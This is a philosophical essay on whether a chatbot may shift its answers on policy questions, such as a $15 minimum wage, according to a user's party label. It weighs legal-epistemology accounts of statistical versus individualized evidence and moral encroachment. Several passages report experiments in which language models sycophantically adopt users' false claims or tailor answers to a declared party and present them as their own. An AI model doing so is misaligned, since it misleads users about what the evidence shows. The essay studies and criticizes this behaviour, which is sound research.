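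A conservative user might still see a parallel with the asbestos workers. The models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested leaned toward the Democrats by default. If that lean is an error, ignoring labels would look neutral but put conservatives at a disadvantage every time, and shifting the answer for a declared Republican would be a rough form of compensation. But the error, if there is one, affects everyone who asks. Shifting the answer by label would leave the error in place for a conservative who doesn't mention her party, and might make it worse for a Democrat. Correcting the default answer is a better remedy.

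One of Ross's supporting principles even counts against the chatbot. He argues that a party that could reasonably have closed a gap in knowledge should bear part of the burden of leaving it open. Bus companies, for example, could fit their vehicles with trackers. A chatbot can usually learn what it needs to know about a user by asking one question, which is easier than installing trackers. Ross's argument does apply when a system cannot ask but must still choose, as when it selects a single leaflet for a household it knows only from a mailing list. In that case, refusing to use the statistics is also a choice that can harm someone.

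### Trusting one's own side

Party membership might also be a reason to trust someone's judgment. This would help connect the user's opinion to the right answer, which the arguments from total evidence and epistemic gaps do not do. Rini (2017), in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology*, argues that it is not always a fault to give extra credence to claims from members of one's own party. A person's party broadly reflects her values, so it can serve, in Rini's words, as "a reasonable proxy for epistemic peerhood" on political and moral questions, meaning a sign that she is about as well placed to judge them as oneself.

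In *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*, Woodard reconstructs the reasoning behind this kind of defense before criticizing it. One of her examples is a voter deciding whether to support an increase in the federal minimum wage. The voter can study the question, suspend judgment, or rely on someone else. Most people lack the time and economic knowledge to study it properly. Suspending judgment on every hard question would leave her without the opinions that democracy expects of citizens. So she should look for a better-informed person who shares her values, because that person will ideally reach the conclusion she would have reached after competent study. Looking within her own party is an easy way to find one. Neil Levy, another defender whom Woodard discusses, adds that people want a source to be benevolent as well as competent, and tend to think their political allies wish them well.

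In *Partisan Epistemology and Misplaced Trust*, Millar (2023) accepts that relying on one's own side is generally reasonable, but objects that people give it too much weight when better sources are available. He cites an experiment by Druckman and colleagues in which participants read a strong argument on one side of a policy and a weak one on the other. Without party cues, their views moved toward the strong argument. When they learned that their party's members of Congress supported the side with the weak argument and the other party opposed it, their views moved toward the weak one. In another study Millar cites, Republicans were 15 percent more likely to endorse a stereotypically liberal policy if they heard that Donald Trump supported it. Millar thinks such people lack *discernment*, the virtue of trusting the right sources on the right topics to the right extent.

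Woodard mainly objects to the claim that party reflects values. She argues that people's party more often shapes their positions on questions of value than the other way around. A voter who adopts her party's view may then be adopting its values too, rather than learning what her own values imply. Woodard also thinks that partisan deference, as people practice it, risks being unreliable and irrational, although some partisans may do it responsibly. Together, her objection and Millar's limit Rini's defense to a fairly narrow range of cases. It works best for a voter who has settled values, trusts her party on questions where those values matter, and has no better source.

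None of these conditions fits a chatbot well. Rini's partisan trusts people because they share her values, but a chatbot belongs to no party. If we treat the lean that Törnberg and Schimmel measured as a kind of allegiance, a model that leaned toward the Democrats and trusted its own side would give a Republican's opinion less weight than a Democrat's. It wouldn't move its answers toward the Republican's views, which is the reverse of what they observed. A model that moves toward whichever party the user names gives members of both parties a trust that Rini justifies only between members of the same party.

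Another defense is that the chatbot could be acting on the user's behalf. A well-informed friend might say, "Since you care most about keeping small firms open, you should probably oppose this." The friend's answer would be correct relative to the user's values, which serve as its premise. A chatbot could reason the same way, but a party label is a poor substitute for that premise. A chatbot can't tell from "conservative Republican" whether the user cares more about small firms, low prices or the wages of people like her brother, and if Woodard is right, her party may have shaped those priorities. A model that reasons this way should also state the premise so that the user can correct it. In the experiments, the models mostly changed their answer and presented it as their own.

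Millar's point about better sources also applies here. The voter in Woodard's example turns to her party because she cannot study the minimum wage herself. An assistant that can summarize the research for her is the kind of alternative she lacked, unless it repeats her party's position instead.

### Sycophancy as ordinary updating

The most recent defense comes from research on the models themselves. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that researchers have overemphasized approval-seeking as a reason models accept users' false beliefs. Models have to revise their answers when a conversation provides new information, and a user's assertion is information, though often weak. On this view, sycophancy is a useful process that gives the user's assertions too much weight.

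To test this, Shapira and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They kept the questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence supporting the wrong option that another model had found most plausible. They varied only the source given for that option, which could be the user's own belief, a friend, a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool.

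The models followed false claims from all these sources, and they followed apparently credible sources far more often than they followed the user. They adopted a source's answer more often as the accuracy stated in the prompt rose from 20 to 50 to 90 percent. When the user and a more credible source gave different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. Sycophancy toward the user would not easily explain this.

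One result fits the idea less well. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when the user presented it as their own than when the user attributed it to a friend or another person. Neither version includes any reason to believe the claim, so the models may be deferring to the user. Another possible explanation is that a user who passes on a friend's answer without endorsing it sounds less sure.

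Shapira and colleagues then tested more directly for a desire for approval. They told models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both conditions. They used a separate task, in which the best choice depended on who would receive the response, to check that the models could use this information. The result is good evidence that the models weren't adjusting their answers to the audience at that moment. It is weaker evidence about where the deference comes from, since training that rewarded agreement could leave a habit of agreeing even when the user won't see the answer. The researchers also told the models in both conditions that only factual correctness counted toward the score, which may have removed any reason to please the user even when she could see the answer.

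In a further test, half of the questions were ones the model had first got wrong, and the added sentence supported the correct answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, against 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Some of Opus's apparent independence is reluctance to change its answer for anyone, since it adopted suggestions from a credible source only 27 percent of the time, against 98 percent for Sonnet. Instructions that warned models only about deferring to users also made them less responsive to credible sources, and among the frontier models the two reductions had a correlation of .87.

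Shapira and colleagues found a similar connection inside two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each, they set to zero 1,000 of the billions of weights that determine its output, choosing those that contributed most to sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from credible sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from credible sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. When they instead used different examples of sycophancy, 70 to 85 percent were the same. So the two behaviors depend partly on the same weights, but much of what produces each may be separate.

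This is a serious argument for tolerating some opinion-only shifts. A user's stated belief can be evidence, and a model that never changed its answers in response would probably also ignore corrections it should accept. But Shapira and colleagues studied factual questions with known answers, and they found no consistent sign that the same mechanism produces flattery about a user's work or excessive approval of her moral views. Contested policy questions may be more like those cases than like factual questions.

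### From a claim to a label

Every prompt in these experiments that was meant to change a model's answer contained a claim about the answer, and even the least credible source endorsed a particular option. No condition described the user without giving her view, so the experiments don't test whether identity alone shifts a model's answer. A user who says "I am a conservative Republican", unlike one who says "I believe the answer is C", gives the model no claim to accept or reject until the model supplies one through the first inference.

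A defender could argue that the model predicts the user's opinion from their group and then updates on the prediction as it would on a stated opinion. A predicted opinion is less certain than a stated one, so it should normally move the answer less. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, however, a group description moved Kimi-K2.5's answers more than a stated opinion did, and the models most sensitive to a group description tended to be the least sensitive to a stated opinion. Shapira and colleagues, by contrast, found that models that followed users more also followed credible sources more. The two studies used different models and tasks, but their results are not what one would expect if group labels and stated opinions affected models through the same updating process.

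To justify an identity-only shift, the defender would first have to show that the label improves the prediction of this user's opinion, given everything else in the conversation. This is likely for party labels on questions that divide the parties. The defender would then need a reason to think that the user's opinion is evidence about the policy, and that it adds something to what the model already knows, including how Republicans in general view the minimum wage. Finally, the shift would have to meet the requirement of total evidence across users. If a Republican and a Democrat ask the same model about a $15 minimum wage at the same time, the research on wages and jobs is the same for both. A reasoner that took both labels into account would give both users the same answer.

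## The case for requiring evidence about the individual

Many philosophers would object to the first inference in the defense of identity-only shifts, the one from a group's frequency to an individual user's opinion. They think this inference is flawed even when the system has the frequency exactly right, because a conclusion about one person needs a kind of evidence that no frequency supplies. They disagree about what is missing, and some of their answers rule out a party label as evidence of the user's opinion much more clearly than others do.

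### The same probability, different verdicts

The psychologist Gary Wells (1992) tested whether ordinary people share the courts' reluctance when they agree on the probability. *The Role of Mental Simulation in Causal Decision Making* (Niedermeier, 1999) describes the design. Participants acted as jurors in a Mrs. Prob's lawsuit against the Blue Bus Company for killing her dog. She is color-blind and could not identify the bus, but only two companies, Blue Bus and Gray Bus, used the road. Some participants read that an official had compared tire tracks from the scene with all ten buses of each company, and that the tracks matched 80 percent of the blue buses and 20 percent of the gray ones. Others read that the official believed a blue bus had killed the dog, based on the result of a matching technique that is correct 80 percent of the time.

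Both groups thought it close to 80 percent likely that a blue bus was responsible. But fewer than 20 percent of the first group ruled against the company, compared with nearly 70 percent of the second. Wells had told both groups to follow the preponderance of the evidence, so they were applying the same standard to the same probability.

Another pair of versions came closer to the philosophers' Blue Bus case. In one, participants learned only that blue buses made up 80 percent of the traffic on the road, and about 8 percent of participants found the company liable. In the other, an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes' drive away had written "blue bus" in his log ten minutes before the accident, and his entries were right 80 percent of the time. About 67 percent of these participants found the company liable. *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*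 (Tripp, 2010) reuses the wording of this second version.

Wells suggested that jurors act on evidence only if their beliefs about what happened would affect whether they believe the evidence. A juror who learned that a gray bus had killed the dog would suspect that the attendant's entry was wrong, but she would have no reason to doubt the traffic figures. Tripp reports that *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) replicated the effect but found evidence against Wells's explanation. When a computer program replaced the human witness, participants accepted its conclusion just as readily. Verdicts seemed to depend more on how easily participants could imagine that a gray bus was responsible, though this explained only part of the difference. The same general pattern appeared across four experiments.

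The reluctance is therefore not a simple misreading of the numbers. It may still be a bias, and it sounds like one because it depends on how easily people can picture a gray bus. Defending it requires identifying a real defect in the evidence.

### Evidence that depends on the fact

Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in 1986 that evidence is individualized when it has an appropriate causal connection to the fact in dispute. Gardiner explains that the evidence may help cause the fact, as when gambling debts lead to a theft; the fact may cause the evidence, as when a thief leaves fingerprints; or the two may share a cause, as when a man's rage leads him to abuse an officer one evening and attack a pedestrian later. Thomson thought that such a connection could "guarantee" a conclusion in a way that a frequency cannot. For example, a newspaper's report of the winning numbers can guarantee, in her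 sense, that a lottery ticket lost, even if the newspaper was more likely to misprint the numbers than the ticket was to win.

A user who writes that she opposes a $15 minimum wage normally does so because she opposes it, so her statement has the causal connection Thomson required. Her party label is a harder case, because if Woodard is right that party often shapes people's positions, being a Republican may be part of why she opposes the increase. The label would then be the same type of evidence as the gambling debts, and Thomson's account would seem to accept it.

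In a similar counterexample, which Gardiner takes from Blome-Tillmann, a man called Oppy walks past a music venue, sees many people gatecrashing, and joins them. The high proportion of gatecrashers helped cause his offense, but that alone still seems too little to hold him liable. One reply is that the evidence is causal only if it includes the fact that Oppy noticed the crowd, which is a fact about him and not a frequency. The same reply works for the user. If she says she follows her party's lead on economic questions, the system learns something about how she formed her opinion that it couldn't learn from her label alone.

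This answers Oppy's objection, but Thomson's idea of a guarantee remains obscure. Gardiner imagines a witness who barely remembers an incident but thinks the perpetrator wore sandals. She may think so because he did wear them, but her testimony still guarantees nothing. The account also has trouble with misleading evidence. If a defendant is innocent, his guilt cannot have caused anything, so it is unclear how there could be individualized evidence against him.

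Enoch and colleagues appeal instead to sensitivity. A belief is *sensitive* if its holder would probably not have held it had it been false. Suppose this user had favored a $15 minimum wage. She would almost certainly still have been a conservative Republican, since few people leave a party over one policy, and the system would still have predicted that she opposed the increase. Its prediction is therefore insensitive. A belief based on her own answer would be sensitive, because she would have answered differently if she had favored the increase.

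This is consistent with the label's likelihood ratio of 4 in the earlier calculation, because the ratio compares different people. Sensitivity concerns whether the label would change if the same person held a different opinion. A label can be much more common on one side of a question and still stay the same when one user changes her mind.

A familiar objection is that no false belief can be sensitive, since its holder has it even though it is false. If courts needed sensitive verdicts, they could never properly convict an innocent person, yet a court can follow strong evidence, do its job well and still be wrong. Much individualized evidence is insensitive too. A friend of the victim may have left fingerprints in the house whether or not he committed the crime. Enoch and colleagues reply that good individualized evidence is sensitive, whereas even the best statistical evidence is not.

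Enoch and colleagues also ask why we should prefer a legal system with more sensitive verdicts to one that is more accurate. They answer that statistical verdicts weaken the incentive to obey the law. A spectator who will be liable whether or not he pays might as well climb the fence. Gardiner finds this unconvincing because the spectator can avoid liability by not entering at all. Also, most thefts and assaults would not have happened if the offender had held back, so there would have been nothing to investigate. She adds that a concern about incentives cannot explain why a person convicted on statistics seems to have been wronged.

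The incentive argument helps even less with a chatbot, which has no reason to deter anyone from opposing a minimum wage. Sensitivity describes the difference between a label and a statement very well, but a chatbot's designers need a reason other than deterrence to care about that difference.

### How easily the prediction could be wrong

Duncan Pritchard's account relies on *safety*. A belief is safe if it is true in all the possible situations that closely resemble the actual one, so that the believer could not easily have been wrong. A conservative Republican who opposes a $15 minimum wage could easily have favored it if, for example, her daughter worked at a supermarket checkout or she had read one persuasive article. A belief that she opposes it, based only on her party label, is therefore unsafe even if it is correct.

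Safety does not obviously allow for reasonable mistakes either. Ross explains that philosophers usually count the actual situation as the nearest possibility, so a false belief cannot be safe. He suggests that more work is needed to decide whether a theory of legal proof must allow acceptable false verdicts. For the chatbot, we could avoid this problem by asking whether a method would easily lead to mistakes across many similar users. But then the account depends heavily on how often the method fails, and a witness who is 70 percent reliable fails quite often.

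On Gardiner's later account, as Ross describes it, evidence meets a standard of proof when it rules out the *relevant alternatives*, the possibilities of error that a court cannot properly ignore at that standard. A more demanding standard makes more alternatives relevant. If one in five conservative Republicans favors the rise, the possibility that this user is one of them is clearly relevant. Her label cannot rule it out, because conservative Republicans who favor the rise have the same label as those who oppose it. Her statement that she opposes the rise does rule it out, unless she has mistyped or is being insincere.

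It is difficult to decide which alternatives are relevant. If an alternative counts because it is common enough, the account begins to look like a probability threshold. A defender could say that relevance depends on the question being asked, so a system trying to find out whether a user opposes a policy cannot ignore the possibility that she supports it, even if few people like her do. That is plausible, but the defender must still explain why the possibility of a mistaken witness can sometimes be ignored. The bus experiments suggest that people may use imagination to decide which alternatives are relevant, but imagination is a poor guide to what a court or a chatbot should ignore.

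On Martin Smith's account, evidence *normically supports* a claim if the claim is true in all the most normal situations in which the evidence holds. If the claim is false, the error needs a special explanation, such as deceit or a failure of eyesight. A post on Oxford University Press's blog compares a false belief about whose bus hit the pedestrian, based on a company's 90 percent market share, to a lost gamble. No special explanation is needed if the bus belonged to another company.

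Suppose a system predicts that a user opposes the rise because 80 percent of conservative Republicans do, but she supports it. The error needs no explanation beyond her being one of the other 20 percent. If she had written that she opposed the rise, her support would need explaining. Perhaps she misread the question, changed her mind, or was arguing a position for practice.

Smith's account is harder to apply to party labels. Smith's notion of normality depends on more than frequency, and "conservative" is partly a name for a set of opinions. If a self-described conservative wanted the government to take over every supermarket, people would reasonably ask how she had come to think so. The label might therefore normically support a prediction that a conservative would oppose the takeover. A $15 minimum wage is a less extreme case, and gender or age would rarely support any prediction about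 it in this way. So Smith's account may permit some first inferences from explicit political labels while rejecting most inferences from demographic ones.

Enoch and colleagues ask why anyone should care whether a mistake needs an explanation, since it harms the person just as much either way. Gardiner replies that a court wrongs an innocent defendant if it convicts them and can only say that some verdicts will be mistaken. This reply is persuasive for a conviction, but much less so for a guess about wages that a user can correct in one line.

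Gardiner also objects that Smith's definition counts irrelevant facts as support. Grass is green in nearly all normal situations. It is therefore green in the most normal situations in which polar bears have elongated hind paws, so on Smith's definition the fact about polar bears supports the claim about grass. She thinks a related notion of normal support might avoid this result, perhaps one that isn't defined in terms of possible situations.

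### Knowing what is probable

All these accounts allow the system to say that the user *probably* opposes the rise. Sarah Moss's account is stricter. In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), she argues that one can know that something is probable, or even .8 likely, without knowing that it is true, but that such knowledge still requires ruling out some possibilities of error. She thinks a civil jury must know that the defendant is probably liable, and that bare statistics often fail to provide even this knowledge.

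Moss explains this with her *rule of consideration*. In many situations where we form beliefs about a person from statistics, she holds, we ought to keep in mind that the person could be an exception. Doing so makes that possibility relevant, and a group frequency cannot rule it out. When the rule applies to the user, the system therefore does not know that the user opposes the rise, and it may not know even that she probably does.

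One might object that a credence of .8 already allows for exceptions, since it leaves a probability of .2 that she supports the rise. Moss could reply that the user may be exceptional in a way that makes .8 itself the wrong credence. Her political label doesn't rule out that she is a union organizer, for example, and if she is, the figure for all conservative Republicans is a bad guide to her view.

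The reply works, but it also seems to apply to witnesses, who may be less reliable than average for people in similar conditions. Moss needs a reason why we owe special consideration to people we judge by group statistics, and the one she gives is moral. Her account therefore depends partly on the claim that moral considerations affect what a person can know.

### Random draws and specific accusations

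Enoch and colleagues remarked that individual evidence is about the individual in a way that statistical evidence is not. A recent proposal, *Statistical Evidence is Random Picking Evidence*, takes up this contrast, and its title suggests a comparison. If 80 percent of conservative Republicans oppose the rise, a person drawn at random from among them has an 80 percent chance of opposing it. The first inference treats the user as if she had been drawn this way, even though she is a particular person who chose to write to the chatbot.

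Without better data, a system that relies on the figure of 80 percent assumes that the user is typical of the people who share her label. The comparison with a random draw is useful because it makes this assumption clear. But this user was not drawn at random. People who announce their party before asking about the minimum wage may be more partisan than those who don't, which would make the figure too low for them. A defender of statistics can adjust for this with better data.

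Di Bello, in *When Statistical Evidence Is not Specific Enough*, proposes judging evidence by how detailed an accusation it can support. In his factory version of the prison yard case, 99 of 100 workers kill a guard, and the police charge one of the 100 at random. The evidence cannot show whether the defendant held the guard, punched him, or did something else. Di Bello argues that a conviction for killing someone requires an account of what the defendant did, and that a probability that he did "something or other" is not enough.

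Distinguishing the suspect from other people is not enough either. Suppose an expensive dress disappears from a shop that had only two customers. One, Feira, belongs to a type of person who steals 99 times out of 100 when unsupervised, while the other belongs to a type who steals once in 100 times. The statistics clearly implicate Feira, but they would implicate her just as strongly on any other visit to any other shop. Di Bello calls them *person-specific* but not *event-specific*.

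How specific the evidence must be depends on what we want to establish. A bank that assigns a borrower a 3 percent risk of default can set her interest rate without knowing whether she will default. A prosecutor might also use statistics to show that a nurse exposed patients to a higher risk of death over many shifts, even without evidence that she caused any particular death. Di Bello does not object to statistics as such. He imagines a machine-learning system that predicts that a named man will rob a bank, with details such as which bank and at what hour, and whose similar predictions are right 99.99999 percent of the time. If the robbery then takes place as predicted, he sees no compelling reason not to convict the man on this evidence alone.

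Di Bello confines his argument to criminal trials, but his distinction is useful for the first inference. A company that wants to know which objections to expect from a million conservative users is in a position like the bank's, and the group's frequency is the right evidence. But a chatbot that writes "since you oppose a higher minimum wage" makes a claim about one user's view on one question. It can't tell from her label whether she objects to any increase, to $15 in particular, or only to a single national figure that would apply to both her county and Seattle.

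This account's weak point is that it has no general rule for how specific evidence must be. Di Bello accepts that the required specificity varies with the type of crime and the questions the parties raise at trial. That makes the account hard to apply in a new setting, though in a conversation the answer is often fairly clear. The more a reply depends on what this particular user thinks, the less a statistic about her party can support it.

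### The test of DNA evidence

If statistics could never establish anything about an individual, courts would have to reject some very strong evidence. In an example from Ross, the victim of a sexual assault in a secluded park cannot describe the attacker. DNA from the crime matches a person whose profile is on file for an unrelated reason, which lawyers call a "cold hit". A forensic scientist puts the chance that the DNA is not that person's at one in ten million. There is no legal consensus on whether a cold hit alone is enough to convict, but Di Bello notes that American appellate courts have upheld convictions that relied crucially on the frequency of genetic profiles.

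The causal and sensitivity accounts can explain why a DNA match is better evidence than the count of spectators at the rodeo. If the suspect committed the assault, that is why his DNA was at the scene. If someone else had committed it, the sample would almost certainly not have matched his profile. The DNA statistic measures how often a match would occur by coincidence, while the share of conservative Republicans who oppose a minimum wage measures how common the opinion is in the group. The user's label would have been the same whichever opinion she held.

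Smith's account handles DNA matches less well. According to Ross, it implies that a DNA match alone does not normically support guilt, because coincidental matches sometimes happen and need no special explanation. Di Bello has objected that the same reasoning might exclude fingerprints and other evidence with well-understood sources of error. Smith could accept that a match alone is not enough and ask for corroboration, but that is hard to defend if the chance of error really is one in ten million. On the relevant alternatives account, a coincidence that rare can be ignored, though its low probability then seems to be part of the reason for ignoring it.

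DNA also shows that a connection with the individual case is not enough by itself. Di Bello gives the example of shoe prints that would match one person in 500,000 by chance. In a country of 330 million people, such prints would fit about 660. If the police had no other evidence, a match would be far from proof, even though the burglar's shoes caused the prints. In Wells's experiment, the guilty bus left the tire tracks, but they also fitted two of the gray buses, and most mock jurors refused to find the company liable.

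The best version of the demand for individualized evidence requires more than high probability. The evidence should make the conclusion probable enough for its purpose, and it should also be the kind of evidence that would be different if the fact in question were different. A DNA match can meet both conditions. A party label may meet the first when nearly everyone in the party agrees, but it usually fails the second.

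### Why a model's statistics do not put labels and statements on a par

Someone might object that a language model has only statistics to work with, because it learned from its training which words tend to occur together. It relies on those patterns when it takes "I oppose a $15 minimum wage" to mean that the user opposes one, just as it does when it interprets "conservative Republican". On this objection, the user's own words are another group label, because they place her among people who write such sentences, most of whom mean them.

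This is partly right, and it is also true of human testimony, since a witness's reliability is a frequency too. Ross notes that the literature has no clear definition of statistical evidence beyond how courts treat it. If evidence counted as statistical whenever the reasoning involved a frequency, almost all evidence would be statistical.

Di Bello offers a better distinction, between what a piece of testimony is about and the error rates we use to judge its reliability. A witness who says "I saw the defendant stab the victim" is describing the event, even if we use studies of other witnesses to decide how far to trust her. Similarly, a user who writes "I oppose a $15 minimum wage" is describing her own opinion, even if the model uses regularities in language to interpret the sentence and decide whether she means it. If the model has only a group label, it has to infer her opinion from how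 common that opinion is in the group.

The origin of the evidence matters, whether a person or a statistical model reads it. A user's opinion normally causes her to write one sentence and not another. If she had held the opposite opinion, she would normally have written the opposite sentence, and even a purely statistical reader could detect the change. Similarly, a bathroom scale can need calibration on a thousand known weights and still respond to the person standing on it. But if two users with opposite opinions submit exactly the same label, no reader, however good, can tell from the label which user holds which opinion.

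This matters even when overall accuracy is the same. Suppose that out of 100 conservative Republicans, 80 oppose the rise and 20 support it. A system that uses only the label and has to choose one answer will predict opposition for all 100, so it will be right about the 80 opponents and wrong about all 20 supporters. Now suppose that a second system ignores the label and uses statements so garbled that it misreads 20 percent of users on each side. It will also be right about 80 people, but they will be 64 opponents and 16 supporters, so it will recognize most of the people who disagree with their group.

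Designers have a reason to care about sensitivity that is unrelated to deterring crime. Insensitive predictions concentrate their errors on users who think differently from their group. Asking those users what they think helps them in particular, even if it makes little difference to average accuracy.

Real statements are usually much clearer than the ones in this calculation. Suppose that 99 percent of users on each side state their opinion accurately, and a conservative Republican writes that she supports the rise. If the system starts from the group frequency, the odds that she supports it are 1 to 4. Her statement has a likelihood ratio of 99, which makes the odds 99 to 4 and the probability about .96. Starting from even odds, the probability would have been .99, so the label lowers the system's confidence a little, but her statement far outweighs it. Using both the label and the statement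 also satisfies the requirement of total evidence.

A user's statements don't always reflect her opinions. She may be joking, copying an essay question, or testing how the chatbot responds to a view she rejects. A model can also fail to use the information in a statement, as Kimi-K2.5 may have done in Fu and colleagues' experiment.

Some evidence falls between a group label and a stated position, such as whether a user writes "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Her opinion on immigration may well affect which term she uses, so her wording can be evidence about her that her party affiliation does not provide. But she may also have picked up the term from a news report she disliked. Her wording is therefore only weak evidence about her as an individual, and a chatbot should not treat it as a stated position.

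### A higher credence without a belief

Most of these accounts set conditions for finding someone liable or for believing something outright, and having a credence of .8 involves neither. A system can raise its credence that a conservative Republican opposes the rise without believing that she does, just as someone can think a lottery ticket very unlikely to win without believing that it has lost. Thomson, Smith and the others can therefore accept the scoring argument for using all the evidence. Moss is a partial exception, because she applies a knowledge standard to judgments of probability too.

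The chatbot could treat its .8 credence that the user opposes the increase as a reason to explain the effects on small businesses first, while still covering the effects on low-paid workers and leaving room for her to say what she thinks. If it instead addresses only an opponent's concerns, or writes that the increase "would go against your values", it treats her opposition as settled rather than probable. The individualized-evidence accounts count against the second reply much more than the first.

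If the chatbot asks the user for her view and she says she opposes a $15 minimum wage, her reply is good evidence of what she thinks. These accounts leave open whether the chatbot should then change its own answer.

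## Whether an accurate inference can wrong the user

A user might object to a guess about her politics even if the group frequency is accurate and the system treats the guess as only probable. Her objection would be moral, so better statistics would not answer it. Philosophers often discuss such objections using a 1995 incident involving the black historian John Hope Franklin. The night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, Franklin gave a party at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where he was one of the first black members and almost every attendant was black. As he walked through the club, a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat.

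In *Radical Moral Encroachment*, Basu adds numbers to a version of the club story in which members and staff dress alike. The club has 500 guests, 5 of whom are black, and 50 staff, all of whom are black. Since 50 of the 55 black people are staff, a guest who takes a black man for staff has a 91 percent chance of being right. A system has weaker grounds if it predicts that a conservative Republican opposes a $15 minimum wage because 80 percent of the group do. So if the guest does something wrong, accuracy alone cannot justify the system's prediction.

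### Four diagnoses

Philosophie.ch's *Don't rush to judgment!* distinguishes four explanations of what went wrong at the club. On the *action view*, the woman's belief that Franklin was staff was rational, and her only fault was acting on it. Those it calls *pragmatists* agree that the belief was rational but think she morally ought not to have held it. Defenders of *statistical deficiency* call the belief irrational because a group frequency never justifies an outright belief about one member. Defenders of *moral encroachment* also call it irrational, but they hold that moral considerations affect how much evidence a justified belief needs, and that she had too little.

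Suppose a chatbot predicts a user's opinion and the prediction has no effect on its reply. On the action view, nothing has gone wrong. A pragmatist could object to the prediction itself. If statistical evidence is not enough to justify outright belief, the system may conclude that the user probably holds that opinion, but not that she does hold it. Under moral encroachment, whether the conclusion is justified depends on the moral stakes.

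The action view is the simplest of these, but it has trouble with what Ross, in *Profiling, Neutrality and Social Equality*, calls *inert profiling*, where nobody acts on the belief. For example, someone at home with a magazine forms opinions about the strangers in the photographs based on their race, or a security guard takes a customer for a shoplifter because of a profile but does nothing because he hates his employer. Ross and Basu both find this objectionable. Basu also imagines a man who tells you that women are bad drivers and promises never to treat them differently, but that example is weaker because telling you is already an act.

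Pragmatism implies that a person must sometimes choose between being rational and being fair. Tamar Gendler, who brought Franklin's story into this debate, accepts this as a real dilemma. Basu, in *The Specter of Normative Conflict*, reports Jennifer Saul's worry that this view would make committed opponents of racism irrational, as their critics already say. An unwelcome conclusion can still be true, so the worry does not refute Gendler. But it helps explain the appeal of moral encroachment, which holds that the belief was never justified, so the person does not have to choose between being rational and being fair.

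### When the cost of error raises the threshold

Moral encroachment extends an older idea about practical stakes. Suppose you ask your wife on a Friday whether the bank opens on Saturdays, and she thinks she has seen it open. Her word is enough if you are in no hurry to deposit your paycheck. But if you will owe overdraft fees unless you deposit it before Monday, her word no longer seems enough, although the evidence is the same. As Basu describes it, a belief is justified only if the evidence makes it probable enough to meet a threshold, and the stakes help to set that threshold.

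A simple model shows how the loss from an error could raise the probability needed to act on a claim. If acting on the claim gains *G* when it is true and loses *L* when it is false, acting has a positive expected value only when the claim's probability is above *L*/(*L* + *G*). This threshold is .5 when the loss equals the gain, .9 when the loss is nine times the gain, and .99 when it is ninety-nine times the gain. The guest's 91 percent is above the .9 threshold but below the .99 threshold. Defenders of moral encroachment apply similar reasoning to the justification of beliefs as well as actions, and they count losses to other people.

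Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, describes a moderate version of moral encroachment by Renée Bolinger, who now publishes as Renée Jorgensen. For Bolinger, accepting a claim means no longer considering that it might be false and being ready to act on it. Accepting that a black guest is staff exposes him to the harms of that mistake, and because his race is visible, many other people could make the same mistake. His race is therefore not enough evidence to accept that he is staff, though a uniform would be.

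Sarah Moss also holds a moderate version. She distinguishes *costly* beliefs, which do harm whether or not they are true, from *risky* ones, which do harm only if they are false, and she thinks it is risk that raises the standard in racial profiling. A victim of a false profile has to face a stereotype that does not fit, and may eventually start to live up to it. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* objects that these harms usually depend on the victim noticing the profiling, and victims often don't. A user is even less likely to notice an identity-only shift, since she does not see the answers other people receive. But she can still be worse off if the adjusted answer is worse.

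When a system could simply ask a user her view of the minimum wage, it needs a high probability of being right to justify guessing. A wrong guess usually does little harm, but a correct one also gains very little. Suppose answering the question takes her ten seconds, and a reply written for the wrong view wastes five minutes. Compared with asking, a correct guess saves ten seconds and a wrong one loses 290, so guessing is better only if the guess is more than about 97 percent likely to be right, and a frequency of 80 percent is well short of that.

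### When the cost of doubt lowers it

*Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* argues that if the harm of a mistaken belief can raise the amount of evidence needed to hold it, the harm of mistakenly withholding belief should be able to lower that amount. In its example, James, a black American, goes to an emergency room with shoulder pain. It is his fourth visit in a month, each with a different complaint, and the hospital attracts people looking for opioids. The doctor finds nothing wrong and does not believe him. Because doctors are more likely to ignore or undertreat black Americans' pain, the paper concludes that the doctor should need less evidence to believe James.

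One might reply that the statistic is just ordinary evidence that doctors misjudge such patients. To answer this, the paper adds Jack, a white patient with the same history who arrives at a time of day when doctors tend to undertreat everyone. The statistical correction is the same for both patients, yet failing to believe James may seem worse. That could be because undertreating James adds to an existing injustice, not because his word is better evidence than Jack's.

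Even if the argument works, it gives little support to guessing a user's opinions. James has told the doctor that he is in pain, and the doctor must decide how readily to believe him. But a user who gives only her party has made no claim about the minimum wage for the system to believe.

### Beliefs that wrong people

Basu thinks that moral stakes differ in kind from practical ones. A forecaster with enough evidence of rain will eventually be justified in believing it will rain, but people resist judging a man by his race however strong the correlation becomes. On her radical version of moral encroachment, a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, an idea called *doxastic wronging* that she developed with Mark Schroeder.

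Basu gives the example of Nathaniel, a visitor from the North who likes to know how well clubs are staffed. He counts every black person he sees at the Cosmos Club as staff, including Franklin, who isn't, and leaves without having treated anyone badly. Basu holds that he wrongs Franklin, and also the waiters he counts correctly, because he is insensitive to the racism that made race such good evidence of who was staff. Schroeder disagrees about the waiters, since he thinks only false beliefs can wrong someone.

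Gardiner reports Basu's broader claim that it is a moral mistake to treat people as subjects to be studied and predicted, as Sherlock Holmes does, even when the conclusion is neutral or flattering. One example is predicting that a scholar has probably read *The New Jim Crow*, a book about race and imprisonment, because she is African American. If this wrongs the scholar, predicting a Republican's view of the minimum wage may wrong the Republican too, even when the prediction is correct.

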